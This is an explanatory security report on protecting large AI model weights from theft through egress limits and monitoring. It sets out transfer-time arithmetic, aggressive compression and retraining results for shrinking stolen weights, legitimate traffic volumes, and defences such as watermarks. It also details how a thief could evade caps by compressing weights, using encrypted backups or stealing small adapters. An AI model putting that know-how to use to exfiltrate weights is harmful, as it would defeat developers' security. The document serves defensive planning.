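# Egress limits and monitoring against the theft of terabyte-scale model weights, and what AI agents could automate

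## Why the size of the file matters in the last stage of a weight theft

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model's answers are good. After that they mostly stay fixed, and a computer combines them with a user's text to work out each reply. Large language models have hundreds of billions of these numbers, also called parameters, and some have trillions. They are stored on disk as an ordinary file, and anyone with a readable copy can run the model without its developer.

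Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a network. For a thief who works over the network, it is the last stage, after breaking in and finding the weights, and the stage at which the file's size is an obstacle. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at hundreds of gigabytes or more. They calculate that the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, take up 1.34 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude, as a terabyte-sized file when the AI company had roughly 300 employees.

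A hypothetical company runs a model with 2 trillion parameters from a site that sends out 1 TB of text a day. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 4 TB.

### What the thief wants, and where it sits

The fullest public account of why anyone would steal weights comes from RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The weights are the end product of everything expensive about an AI model: computing time, training data and improvements in method. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model requires all of those inputs, but someone who has the weights needs only enough hardware to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND notes that a thief might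 infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

A paid account with the developer is a poor substitute for stolen weights, because the developer monitors what customers do and blocks some of it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main reason for guarding the weights is that a thief who runs the model on outside hardware escapes both the monitoring and the safeguards. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

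The file exists in several places. Training clusters, the large groups of linked processors on which a developer trains a model, save copies during training. Storage systems keep the finished version, and backups hold another copy. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, hold the weights in memory while the model is in service. Researchers who study or modify the model also need access, and some customers run it on their own premises. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the ways a theft can succeed. Its recommendations on copying get stricter as the expected attacker gets stronger, and range from searching the network for stray copies to keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations.

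Companies usually keep such machines in a segmented network, which is divided into zones with controlled crossings between them. The weight enclave is the isolated zone where unencrypted weights may be used. Egress is traffic that leaves a network or a protected zone within it, and an egress limit caps how much data may leave per second or per day. Many companies also run data-loss prevention (DLP), software that inspects files and traffic for protected content and blocks or reports what it finds. DLP has to recognise the content, which is difficult once someone has encrypted or reformatted it, whereas an egress limit works the same way whatever the bytes contain.

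### From a readable copy to a working one outside

Anthropic divides the attacks it prepares for into phases. The attacker first compromises a system, then spreads to other machines or gains higher permissions, and finally acquires and exfiltrates the target. This last phase has several parts, which differ in how hard they are for the attacker and in what a defender can see.

The first step is staging, which means gathering and preparing the data inside the victim's network. A model too large for one machine may be split across several, and a second copy of several terabytes takes up disk space and creates internal traffic. Defenders may notice this, though large transfers inside a data centre are not suspicious in themselves. In the small cluster that Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored, routine loading of a model onto the processors produced a spike well above the traffic from answering requests.

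Compression makes the file smaller, but it takes computing time and, past a certain point, damages the model. How far the file can be compressed is an empirical question, and RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file in memory. Splitting the file makes each piece smaller without changing the total, so it affects alarms triggered by single transfers but not a limit on the total.

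The transfer moves the pieces across the boundary, and it is the only step that an egress limit directly affects. The thief then reassembles the file on machines that the defender cannot see, and the defender's network can no longer help prevent the theft.

### How long the transfer takes

The basic relation is simple:

transfer time = size ÷ rate

Network engineers state rates in bits per second, but file sizes are in bytes of eight bits each, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so a thief could start after the evening shift leaves and finish before midnight. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, which averages 9.3 megabits per second, the same terabyte takes 10 days. That average is less than a hundredth of the speed of the gigabit connection.

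Both figures are minimum times, because they assume that the thief can use the whole allowance and that nothing interrupts the transfer. At the invented site, legitimate traffic already uses 1 TB a day. A thief who could replace all of it with pieces of the 4 TB file would finish in four days, but customers would notice at once that they had stopped getting answers. If the thief could only add 1 percent to the normal traffic, or 10 GB a day, the theft would take 400 days.

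The rate in the formula is the total across every exit the thief can use. If each server is capped at 100 GB a day, ten compromised servers can together send out a terabyte a day. A defender therefore has to set the limit for the enclave as a whole, and a forgotten connection that bypasses the limit can undo it.

A low transfer rate prolongs the theft, which hurts the thief in two ways. Each extra day gives somebody another chance to notice and cut the connection. The model also loses value, since one that was the best in the world when the copying began may be unremarkable by the time it ends. RAND makes a version of this point, that a slow enough transfer makes the theft less useful as well as less feasible. The thief can respond by shrinking the file, because at a given rate, halving the size halves the transfer time.

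### Why size helps this defender and few others

Most secrets are small files. The table applies the same two rates to a few of them, using an illustrative size for the source code.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | under a microsecond | under a millisecond |
| A company's source code | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 14 minutes |
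| Model weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 10 days |
| Weights of the invented model | 4 TB | 8.9 hours | 40 days |

An egress limit that stretches the theft of the weights to ten days would let the source code out in a quarter of an hour. To delay the code for ten days as well, the defender would have to cap egress at 100 megabytes a day, which is hardly enough for an office's e-mail. No workable cap would protect passwords and keys. RAND likewise treats a model's architecture as harder to protect than its weights, partly because an engineer can memorize the architecture.

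A file's large size helps defenders only if little data normally leaves the system. A video service also has enormous files, but it routinely sends them to customers, so a stolen film would go unnoticed among the legitimate ones. A language model is unusual in that a very large file produces relatively little text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 processors serving DeepSeek-R1 needs to send out on the order of 1.4 megabytes per second, if each token (a word or a piece of one) takes two bytes. At that rate, the group would need about eleven days to send as much data as one copy of the weights, stored at two bytes per weight. The estimate is rough, and a large company runs many such groups at once, so the advantage shrinks as the service grows. It is also smaller for models that produce images or video, because they send more data per request.

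### Where the idea comes from

Two texts from 2024 set out the case for limiting what leaves the machines that hold the weights. One is the RAND report, which bases its recommendations on five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. SL1 is for amateurs, and SL2 is for professionals who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. An SL4 system can likely withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. An SL5 system is defined only as one that could "plausibly" thwart most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

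Rate limits first appear at SL3, as one of several ways to let staff work with the weights without being able to copy them freely. Approved researchers may run any code on a server that holds the weights, provided that its total output per year stays below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights. RAND gives the example of an output channel limited to 400 kilobytes per hour, which would take about 285 years to transmit 1 TB. It also suggests a more convenient variant, a personal quota of 1 GB a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. This is much weaker than it looks, because an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could move 1 TB in 20 months, or 60 percent of it in a year.

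At SL4 the limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside, and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables of limited bandwidth. The suggested total is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, with the caveat that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. For the invented model, that is 200 GB. The site sends out 1 TB of text a day, so it would use up that allowance in less than five hours.

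That gap may explain a disagreement that RAND reports among its experts. Some considered rate limits an incredibly useful tool that need not disturb legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm that work. The first view is easy to defend for a research server, where a few dozen people need to see graphs and test scores. It is much harder to defend for a public service with millions of users, because legitimate traffic in a year can be many times the size of the weights.

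In a February 2024 post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping the total upload from the public service's inference servers. The cap would leave room for customers' answers but be too low for the weights to get out, even if an intruder had taken complete control of those servers. Whether such a cap is possible depends on how much text the company sends and how well it can compress that text, and Greenblatt gave rough estimates of both. Rinberg, who researches how to detect hidden data in model outputs, starts from that post, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin also cite Greenblatt for the idea. Anthropic has since adopted limits of this kind, which *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied its May 2025 report, describes as preliminary.

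### What the argument takes for granted

The case for egress limits assumes that an intruder has already got past the passwords, permissions and encryption to readable weights, and is working over the network. Assuming that the other defences have failed is deliberately pessimistic, because that is when a limit matters most. A defender who counts on encryption to stop the theft has not yet tested the limit.

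Many threats to a model call for defences other than egress limits and monitoring. RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker might try to reach the weights, including bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers' equipment. Someone who carries a disk out of the building moves terabytes without producing any network egress. Someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers never touches the file, and an intruder who only wants to use the model on the developer's own machines doesn't need to move it.

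Encrypted copies are a less obvious gap. Suppose a backup of the weights sits outside the enclave, on a system with no egress limit, because everyone regards an encrypted file as harmless. A thief can copy that file at full speed and then needs only the key. With the 256-bit encryption that RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, the key is 32 bytes long, too small for a limit on volume to delay its theft. A defender who relies on file size must therefore either apply the limit to the encrypted copies as well or keep the key where no intruder on the network can read it. For SL4, RAND recommends the second option, using processors that generate the key inside protected hardware and never release it. In mid-2024, RAND considered this technology promising but not yet ready for production.

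## Working out how small a useful stolen copy could be

The most that a thief has to send is the full file, and its size follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Bits per parameter means the storage used for each number in the model. Training commonly leaves each number in 16 bits, and a developer can then round the numbers to a coarser scale, which engineers call quantization. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, four bits can distinguish 16, and two bits only four. Fewer bits make a smaller and usually less faithful copy. For the invented model of 2 trillion parameters, the formula gives these sizes, shown with the time each would take under a cap of 100 GB a day:

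| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 TB | 40 days |
| 8 | 2 TB | 20 days |
| 4 | 1 TB | 10 days |
| 2 | 500 GB | 5 days |
| 1 | 250 GB | 2.5 days |

Real files are somewhat larger because they must also store scale factors, which turn the rounded numbers back into approximate weights. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) stores one scale factor for every 128 weights, which raises a nominal 2 bits per weight to 2.13. Developers also tend to leave some parts of a model at higher precision.

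### File sizes of current models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide a check on the formula. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer's description of its 2026 model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored as 4-bit numbers, which should take up 1.4 TB. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, gives the full file size as 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, so its file should take up at least 800 GB.

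Companies that keep their weights secret seldom publish parameter counts. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists egress bandwidth controls among its notable security measures and says they make attempts to steal "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The invented model would fit that description at 16 or 8 bits. But the phrase doesn't specify the parameter count or the precision, so outsiders can't use it to work out how small a 2-bit copy would be.

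Confusing units can mislead a defender who does this sum, because a gibibyte is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte. *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026), a model card on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the size of the original as 1,453.8 gibibytes, which is the same 1.56 TB. The compressed copy it describes is 864.81 gibibytes, or 929 GB, at 2.673 bits per weight. Dividing the copy's size in bits by the bits per weight gives 2.78 trillion weights, close to the official count, so the formula fits this case well.

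The other is the label on a compressed copy. Unsloth's "2-bit" version of Kimi K3 is 861.3 GB, or about 2.5 bits per parameter, and its "1-bit" version is 594 GB, or 1.7 bits. A defender who took the "1-bit" label literally would expect a file of 350 GB.

How far the weights can shrink also depends on their starting precision. When Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) reduced a model of 1 trillion parameters from 16 bits to 4, the file shrank by about 75 percent. Kimi K3 is released at 4 bits, so converting it to another 4-bit format saves almost no space. Claims that weights can shrink sixteenfold are usually measured from 16 bits. If the company already stores a 4-bit version for its inference servers, a thief who finds it starts with a quarter of the data and can shrink it only another fourfold by going down to 1 bit.

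### Why a thief can compress harder than the developer

A company compresses its model to serve customers more cheaply. Processors must be able to use the compressed numbers quickly for every token of every reply, and customers must not notice a drop in quality. These requirements rule out many compression methods. Dadgarnia and colleagues distinguish simple formats, which run fast but lose accuracy below 3 or 4 bits, from elaborate formats, which keep more accuracy at 2 or 3 bits but are hard to implement and add little speed.

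The thief needs the weights compressed only while moving them out. Afterward, the thief can expand them to full size, however slowly, and run them as an ordinary model. The thief can also train the model briefly to repair the damage from rounding. A company could do this too, but it would have to compress the repaired model again before serving it.

Retraining requires suitable text, processors and people who know how to train large models. Attackers with more of these resources can accept smaller copies. A state programme or a rival developer may have all of them, while a criminal group that hopes to sell or run the copy straight away may have none.

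The thief has to compress the weights on the victim's machines before sending them, and this work can attract attention. The better methods need substantial computing resources. The one Dadgarnia and colleagues use, for example, keeps extra data in memory that typically takes up two to five times as much space as the weights it is working on. A thief who hurries, or who has little computing power inside the network, will probably have to send a larger file than the best published results suggest.

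### What happened to two small models at one or two bits

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, ran the main public experiment on compressing model weights for theft. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to three sizes, then decompressed each copy and retrained it on 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the original training. They then did the same with Qwen2-7B, but retrained it on only 50 million tokens.

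They measured the results by accuracy on MMLU and loss on C4. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25 percent. C4 is a collection of web text, and a model's loss on it is lower when it predicts the next token better.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU (%) | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 |
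| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

(Anyone who looks up the original table should know that its rows labelled "low compression" hold the copies with the fewest bits.)

At 1.15 bits, the compressed copy of the smaller model was one fourteenth the size of the original and lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. As a control, Brown and colleagues gave the same retraining to a model filled with random numbers, and it scored 25.6, no better than guessing. The knowledge must therefore have survived in the compressed weights rather than come from the retraining. A copy of the same size made with a standard compression method, designed for running models efficiently, scored 23.5.

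The loss on web text is less favorable to the thief. It rises from 3.28 to 3.69, which means that the copy assigns the correct next token about a third less probability, averaged over the text. A model can apparently keep its ability to pick the right answer from four options while becoming noticeably worse at writing.

The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it lost 22 points on MMLU, about half of its lead over guessing. It scored 48.5, while the smaller model scored 56.5 in its original form and 55.5 at about 2 bits. A thief who could choose between the two would have done better to take the smaller one, in a copy less than a third the size. At 3 bits, the method designed for theft no longer had an advantage, since the standard method scored 65.6.

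The experiment can't settle whether larger models compress less well, because Qwen2-7B got a twentieth of the retraining that the smaller model did, despite having more than four times as many parameters to repair. More retraining would presumably have recovered some of the loss, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

### How far the claim of 16 to 100 times holds up

Brown and colleagues summarise their findings as compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure slightly overstates their results. Sixteenfold compression would be exactly 1 bit per parameter, but their best result near that point is 1.15 bits, or about fourteenfold, and it comes from one small model on a knowledge test.

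There is much less evidence for the upper figure. The smallest copy with an MMLU score, at 0.58 bits per parameter, was about 28 times smaller than the original and scored 8 points lower. A hundredfold compression would leave 0.16 bits per parameter, or about one bit for every six parameters. For compression that heavy, Brown and colleagues rely mainly on Llama-3-70B, which they suggest might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, because the restored parameters differed little, on average, from the originals. They did not run full evaluations of the Llama models because they lacked the computing resources.

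A small average error in the weights, though encouraging for a thief, doesn't show how well the model performs, because some weights affect the answers far more than others and the average can hide large errors in them. Brown and colleagues did retrain very small models and measure their predictions, but their account leaves it unclear where performance starts to fall off quickly. The text gives about 0.1 bits, while a figure caption gives 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model.

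A 160-fold compression would shrink the invented model from 4 TB to 25 GB, which an attacker could send out in six hours under a cap of 100 GB a day. If that copy worked, egress limits would be of little use for a public service. Nobody has shown that a copy compressed that far would work, and the measured results fall well short of it. But Brown and colleagues found that weight error fell as models grew, both within one family of small models and between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, so what happens at 2 trillion parameters remains unknown.

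### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Several papers from 2026 compress models for ordinary use rather than theft. Most current frontier-scale open models are mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so it needs about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but the file has to contain all 2.8 trillion.

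The results for small mixture-of-experts models would reassure a defender, because accuracy fell sharply at 2 bits. In *GEMQ* (2026), the MMLU score of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model of 15.7 billion parameters, fell from 54.90 to 47.37 at 2.5 bits and to 28.61, barely above guessing, at 2 bits. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), Mixtral 8x7B scored 67.85 at full precision, 64.84 at 3 bits and 50.34 at 2 bits. Most of each drop came in the last step, from 2.5 or 3 bits to 2.

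Those scores depend heavily on the compression method. For a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model at 2 bits, *KBVQ-MoE* (2026) reports an average of 62.78 across seven tests, against 68.07 for the original. An older method scored 49.07 at the same size, and plain rounding scored 25.64. A defender who had tested with the older method would have concluded that a 2-bit copy was hardly worth stealing, but the newer method has since recovered most of the loss.

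Larger models also seem to lose less when compressed. Dadgarnia and colleagues compressed two versions of Llama 3.1 to 2.13 bits per weight. Averaged over five tests of reasoning and common sense, the 8-billion-parameter version lost 5.2 points and the 70-billion-parameter version lost 3.4. They then applied the method to Kimi-K2.5. This is the most relevant published test for a model like the invented one, because Kimi-K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters. They reduced the weights of most of the experts from about 4.5 bits to 2.13 and left the rest of the model unchanged.

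On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score dropped from 89.29 to 76.57. On a coding test it rose from 61.37 to 69.37. Compression is unlikely to make a model better at programming, so the rise mainly shows that such scores can shift by several points for other reasons. Dadgarnia and colleagues attribute the uneven results partly to the sample texts used to guide the compression, which were mostly mathematics and code. A later trial with more varied texts left a substantially smaller gap on the science questions, but it used the next version of the model, so the comparison is only rough. On texts longer than 32,000 tokens, the compressed copy lost only 0.5 to 3.4 points.

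Below 2 bits, the evidence on large models comes from people who distribute compressed copies, and it conflicts. Unsloth reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 90 percent for its 2-bit version of Kimi K3 and 78.9 percent for its 1-bit version. This is presumably how often the copy and the original would choose the same next token. But Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* warns against using 1-bit copies for agentic work, in which a model operates other software to carry out a task. Accuracy at predicting 32 tokens falls from around 25 percent to under 10 percent just below the company's main 2-bit format. The copies repeat themselves, sometimes return nothing, and keep only general knowledge.

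A second Hugging Face card, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, gives far more optimistic figures. It describes a 330 GB copy, or 0.94 bits per parameter, that scores 79.49 percent on MMLU, against 85 for the original, and the same as the original on a basic programming test. At that rate, the invented model would come to about 236 GB. These are an individual publisher's own figures for a method not disclosed on the card. The tests also consist of short, self-contained problems, where the failures that Unsloth describes would be least likely to appear.

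None of these experiments on large models included retraining to repair the copy, and the experiment that did used models with no more than 7 billion parameters. None of them tested what a well-equipped thief would do, which is compress a very large model hard and then retrain it at length, so the published losses on large models probably overstate the losses such a thief would face.

### What makes a copy useful

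A stolen copy's value to a thief depends on how it compares with models anyone can download for free, such as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If compression lowered either closed model's score by 13 points, as it did Kimi-K2.5's, the stolen copy would be worse at science questions than the free model. The gap between closed and open models is wider on other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, Moonshot reports that Claude Fable 5 scores almost 10 points higher than Kimi K3 when neither model uses tools.

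The smallest useful copy is the least data from which a thief could rebuild a model worth having, which depends on which thief the defender is worried about. A thief who wants to compete with the developer has a fairly high standard, and it rises whenever a better open model appears. Someone who wants answers that the developer's safeguards block may be content with a copy that has kept its knowledge but can no longer work as an agent. An intelligence service that wants to study how the model responds to attacks might care less about exam results than about how closely the copy resembles the original.

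The definition also assumes that the thief needs the whole model. Brown and colleagues likewise assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. This is reasonable for a model that uses all its layers for every answer, but it has not been tested much for mixtures of experts.

### Defences that alter the weights

If compression makes theft practical, a developer might try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this by retraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty on weights that follow similar patterns, since compression exploits such patterns. The weights became 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, as measured by the error in the weights. The effect was noisy, but it was most consistent for the smallest copies.

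If the gain carried over in full to the invented model, the 500 GB copy would grow to between 515 and 550 GB, and stealing it would take 4 to 12 hours longer under a cap of 100 GB a day. Lowering the cap by a tenth would delay the theft as much without changing the model, so the method in its present form is hardly worth the risk to a finished product.

Brown and colleagues' next defence periodically transforms the weights on the server without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times should no longer fit together. They defeated this scheme themselves and conclude that it is not sufficient alone, so a defender should not count on it for any extra time.

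They favour a forensic watermark, a hidden signature that identifies a stolen copy. They encoded 128 bits recording when and where a particular copy was in use, and spread them as tiny changes over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one processor. After they trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

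That takes little enough work that a company could mark every server's copy differently, and investigators could use a recovered mark to find out which server leaked and when. But the watermark was tested against only light retraining. In the same paper, the thief compresses the model to about 1 bit per parameter and then retrains it on 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. Brown and colleagues did not test the mark against compression or, they say, against deliberate removal. Investigators also need the stolen weights to read the mark, and a thief who runs the model in private never has to reveal them. A watermark may help trace a theft afterwards, but it doesn't make the file larger or slow its transfer.

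### Small files that need other protection

Some valuable weights are tiny. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that specialises an existing model, for example in a company's own documents or in medical questions, and is commonly 10 to 200 MB. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, a thief could copy out a 200 MB adapter in about three minutes and a 10 MB one in about nine seconds. The cap would have to be 20 MB a day to make the theft of the 200 MB adapter take ten days.

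An adapter is useless without the model it was built for, so the risk from its theft depends on whether that model is secret. If it is, the size of the main file protects both. If a company has built its adapter on an open model, the adapter is the only secret part, and size protects it no better than it protects source code. The company has to rely on access controls and encryption instead.

### The size to plan for

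A defender should base the egress limit on the size of the smallest useful copy, not the size of the file on disk. From here on, we assume that the smallest useful copy of the invented model is 500 GB, which is 2 bits for each of its 2 trillion parameters. If the limit is low enough that stealing the 4 TB file would take 40 days, stealing the 500 GB copy would take five.

The two-bit figure is a judgement about where the better evidence ends. A model with 1 trillion parameters has kept much of its ability at 2.13 bits without any retraining, and a thief who retrains should do at least as well. With scale factors included, a practical copy of that kind would be about 530 GB, so rounding down to 500 GB is slightly cautious. RAND's advice to assume a file at least ten times smaller than the one in memory gives a similar figure, 400 GB.

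The true figure could well be lower. The results for Qwen2-1.5B and the unconfirmed ones for Kimi K3 make 1 bit per parameter conceivable, and the copy would then be 250 GB. Brown and colleagues assume half a bit when they estimate how long a theft would take, which would mean 125 GB here, but they call that assumption extreme. The figure could also be higher if the thief needs a copy nearly as good as the original, which may take 3 or 4 bits per parameter, or 750 GB to 1 TB. A company that cares mainly about state attackers has reason to plan for 250 GB, because they are the ones who can afford the retraining.

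Better compression methods will shrink the smallest useful copy, but a copy will also have to perform better to be useful as open models improve. A company can narrow the range by compressing and retraining its own model inside the weight enclave and testing the result, and it should repeat this for each new model. Until it has done so, it can scale any transfer time based on 500 GB in proportion to the copy size it assumes.

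## Measuring legitimate traffic and setting the limit

An egress limit can't be lower than the amount of data customers must receive. If the invented site capped its egress at 100 GB a day while its customers requested 1 TB of answers a day, nine in ten answers would never arrive. The defender therefore has to measure the legitimate traffic, shrink it where possible and add room for busy periods.

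### Comparing a model's answers with its weights

Greenblatt argues for a cap by comparing the number of tokens a model produces over its working life with its number of parameters. A developer that spends far more computing power on serving customers than on training would usually do better to train a stronger model. Greenblatt therefore expected a company's best model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training, and perhaps far fewer. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Most tokens processed in service are in the prompts and documents the model reads, which never have to leave the site. The output that does leave could be roughly comparable in size to the weights.

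For the invented model, the rule gives 40 trillion training tokens. If customers' use also came to 40 trillion tokens, and a tenth of those were answers, the site would send out 4 trillion tokens over the model's life, or 8 TB at two bytes each. Tenfold compression would reduce that to 800 GB, not far above the smallest useful copy's 500 GB. If a site's lifetime traffic were below 500 GB, it could cap the total below that size, so that no thief could get a useful copy out over the network. With ten times as much use, legitimate traffic would be far too large for such a cap.

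In 2024 Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that such a cap could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt also estimated about a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These are the guesses of one informed person, who had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject and claims no security expertise.

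The invented site can't have the guarantee because it sends out 500 billion tokens a day and reaches 4 trillion in eight days. In a year it sends 365 TB, about 91 times the size of its weights, so its cap can only delay a theft.

In Greenblatt's own example, a guess about GPT-6 when it was still two generations away, the weights compress to 100 TB and the model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books come to 10 TB, a tenth of the weights. The comparison looks worse for egress limits now. The model sizes that have become public since then are a few terabytes, and the best measured rate for lossless compression of chat text is about 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, the books would be 144 TB.

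Greenblatt later became more doubtful, because developers had begun to build smaller models. OpenAI's o1-mini produced 220 tokens a second, and from that speed Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that it had about 100 billion parameters. Such models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so developers want to keep the cost of each token low. But customers usually don't need to receive the reasoning. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, only a tenth of its output has to leave the site. Smaller models therefore weaken the case for egress limits less than they first appeared to. Some models are also still much larger, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

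The argument is weakest for a company's cheaper models, which are smaller and answer far more requests. If they share an enclave with the flagship model, the cap that protects the flagship has to be raised to fit their traffic. A company can avoid this by giving the flagship its own enclave and connection.

### Outside estimates of text traffic

The invented site's 1 TB a day is based on Rinberg's rough estimate of how much text OpenAI produces. Rinberg compared that estimate with the size of a frontier model, about 1 TB. At that rate, an intruder who took over the whole connection could copy the model in a day.

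Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He assumed that half of these tokens were answers, which is probably too high, and that OpenAI produces four times as much output. Rinberg also miscalculated the size of a trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. Correcting this error gives 4 TB a day. If only a tenth of the tokens were answers, the corrected estimate would be 0.8 TB a day, so the original figure may be about right.

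A commenter on Rinberg's estimate started instead from Google's volume, about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those tokens were answers, and ten data centres shared the traffic equally, Google was sending out about 7 TB of text a day, or 700 GB per data centre. Both the share of answers and the number of data centres are guesses. Google's volume had doubled in the two months before July, so the commenter supposed it might have grown another sixteenfold over the next eight. The commenter's final estimate was 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, for models of 1 to 10 TB.

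Growth since then has been much slower than that. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the volume in May 2026 was over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, a little more than three times the July 2025 figure. That would be about 2 TB a day from each of ten data centres, near the bottom of the commenter's range.

Google's API, through which customers' own software uses its models, processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the autumn of 2025 (Google, 2025) and 19 billion by the following May. *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) quotes Pichai's figure of nearly 32 billion for late October 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was 40 percent more than three months earlier. OpenAI (2025) gave a figure of 6 billion tokens a minute for its own API, excluding ChatGPT.

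The table converts these volumes into text sent out per day, assuming that a tenth of the tokens are in answers and that each token takes two bytes.

| Service | Tokens processed per day | Text sent out per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB |
| Google's API, October 2025 | 10 trillion | 2 TB |
| Google's API, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 9.2 TB |
| All Google services, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 21 TB |

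These are all rough outside estimates, and the companies don't publish what share of tokens are answers. Rinberg surveyed about 20 colleagues and found that their use of models took in about 20 times as much data as it sent back. That ratio would halve the figures in the last column. The totals also combine large and small models, and they may include reasoning that customers never receive. On the other hand, the figure of two bytes per token assumes that the site sends each token as a number. As ordinary text, an English token takes about four bytes, before any web formatting.

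A defender inside the company can measure this traffic instead of guessing. The useful measurement is the number of bytes that cross the enclave's boundary each minute, recorded over several weeks and including packet headers and retransmissions.

### Images, audio and video

Pictures raise the allowance quickly. Suppose an answer at the hypothetical site averages 500 tokens, so the site sends a billion answers a day, and one answer in a thousand includes a 1 MB picture. The million pictures add 1 TB a day, as much as all the uncompressed text. They are already compressed, so they won't shrink much further. If compressing the text reduces it to 100 GB, pictures make up more than nine tenths of the traffic.

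Real services generate far more images. Pichai reports that customers had generated more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026. If each image is 1 MB and the total is spread over a full year, that is 137 TB a day, more than six times the estimate for all of Google's text.

Speech takes up less space than pictures but far more than text. A minute of speech at a modest 3 kilobytes per second is 180 kilobytes, while the same words as compressed text take about 40 bytes. A ten-second video at 5 megabits per second is about 6 megabytes.

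The simplest remedy is to keep the image, speech and video generators in a separate enclave. The language model then sends them a short written instruction, and their heavy traffic doesn't count towards the cap that protects the language model's weights. This works only while the generators and the language model are separate models. Google's Gemini Omni, which Pichai describes as able to produce any kind of output from any kind of input, began with video and will later add images and text. If a company's most valuable model generates images itself, its cap has to be large enough to let them through.

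### Separate budgets for staff, research and training

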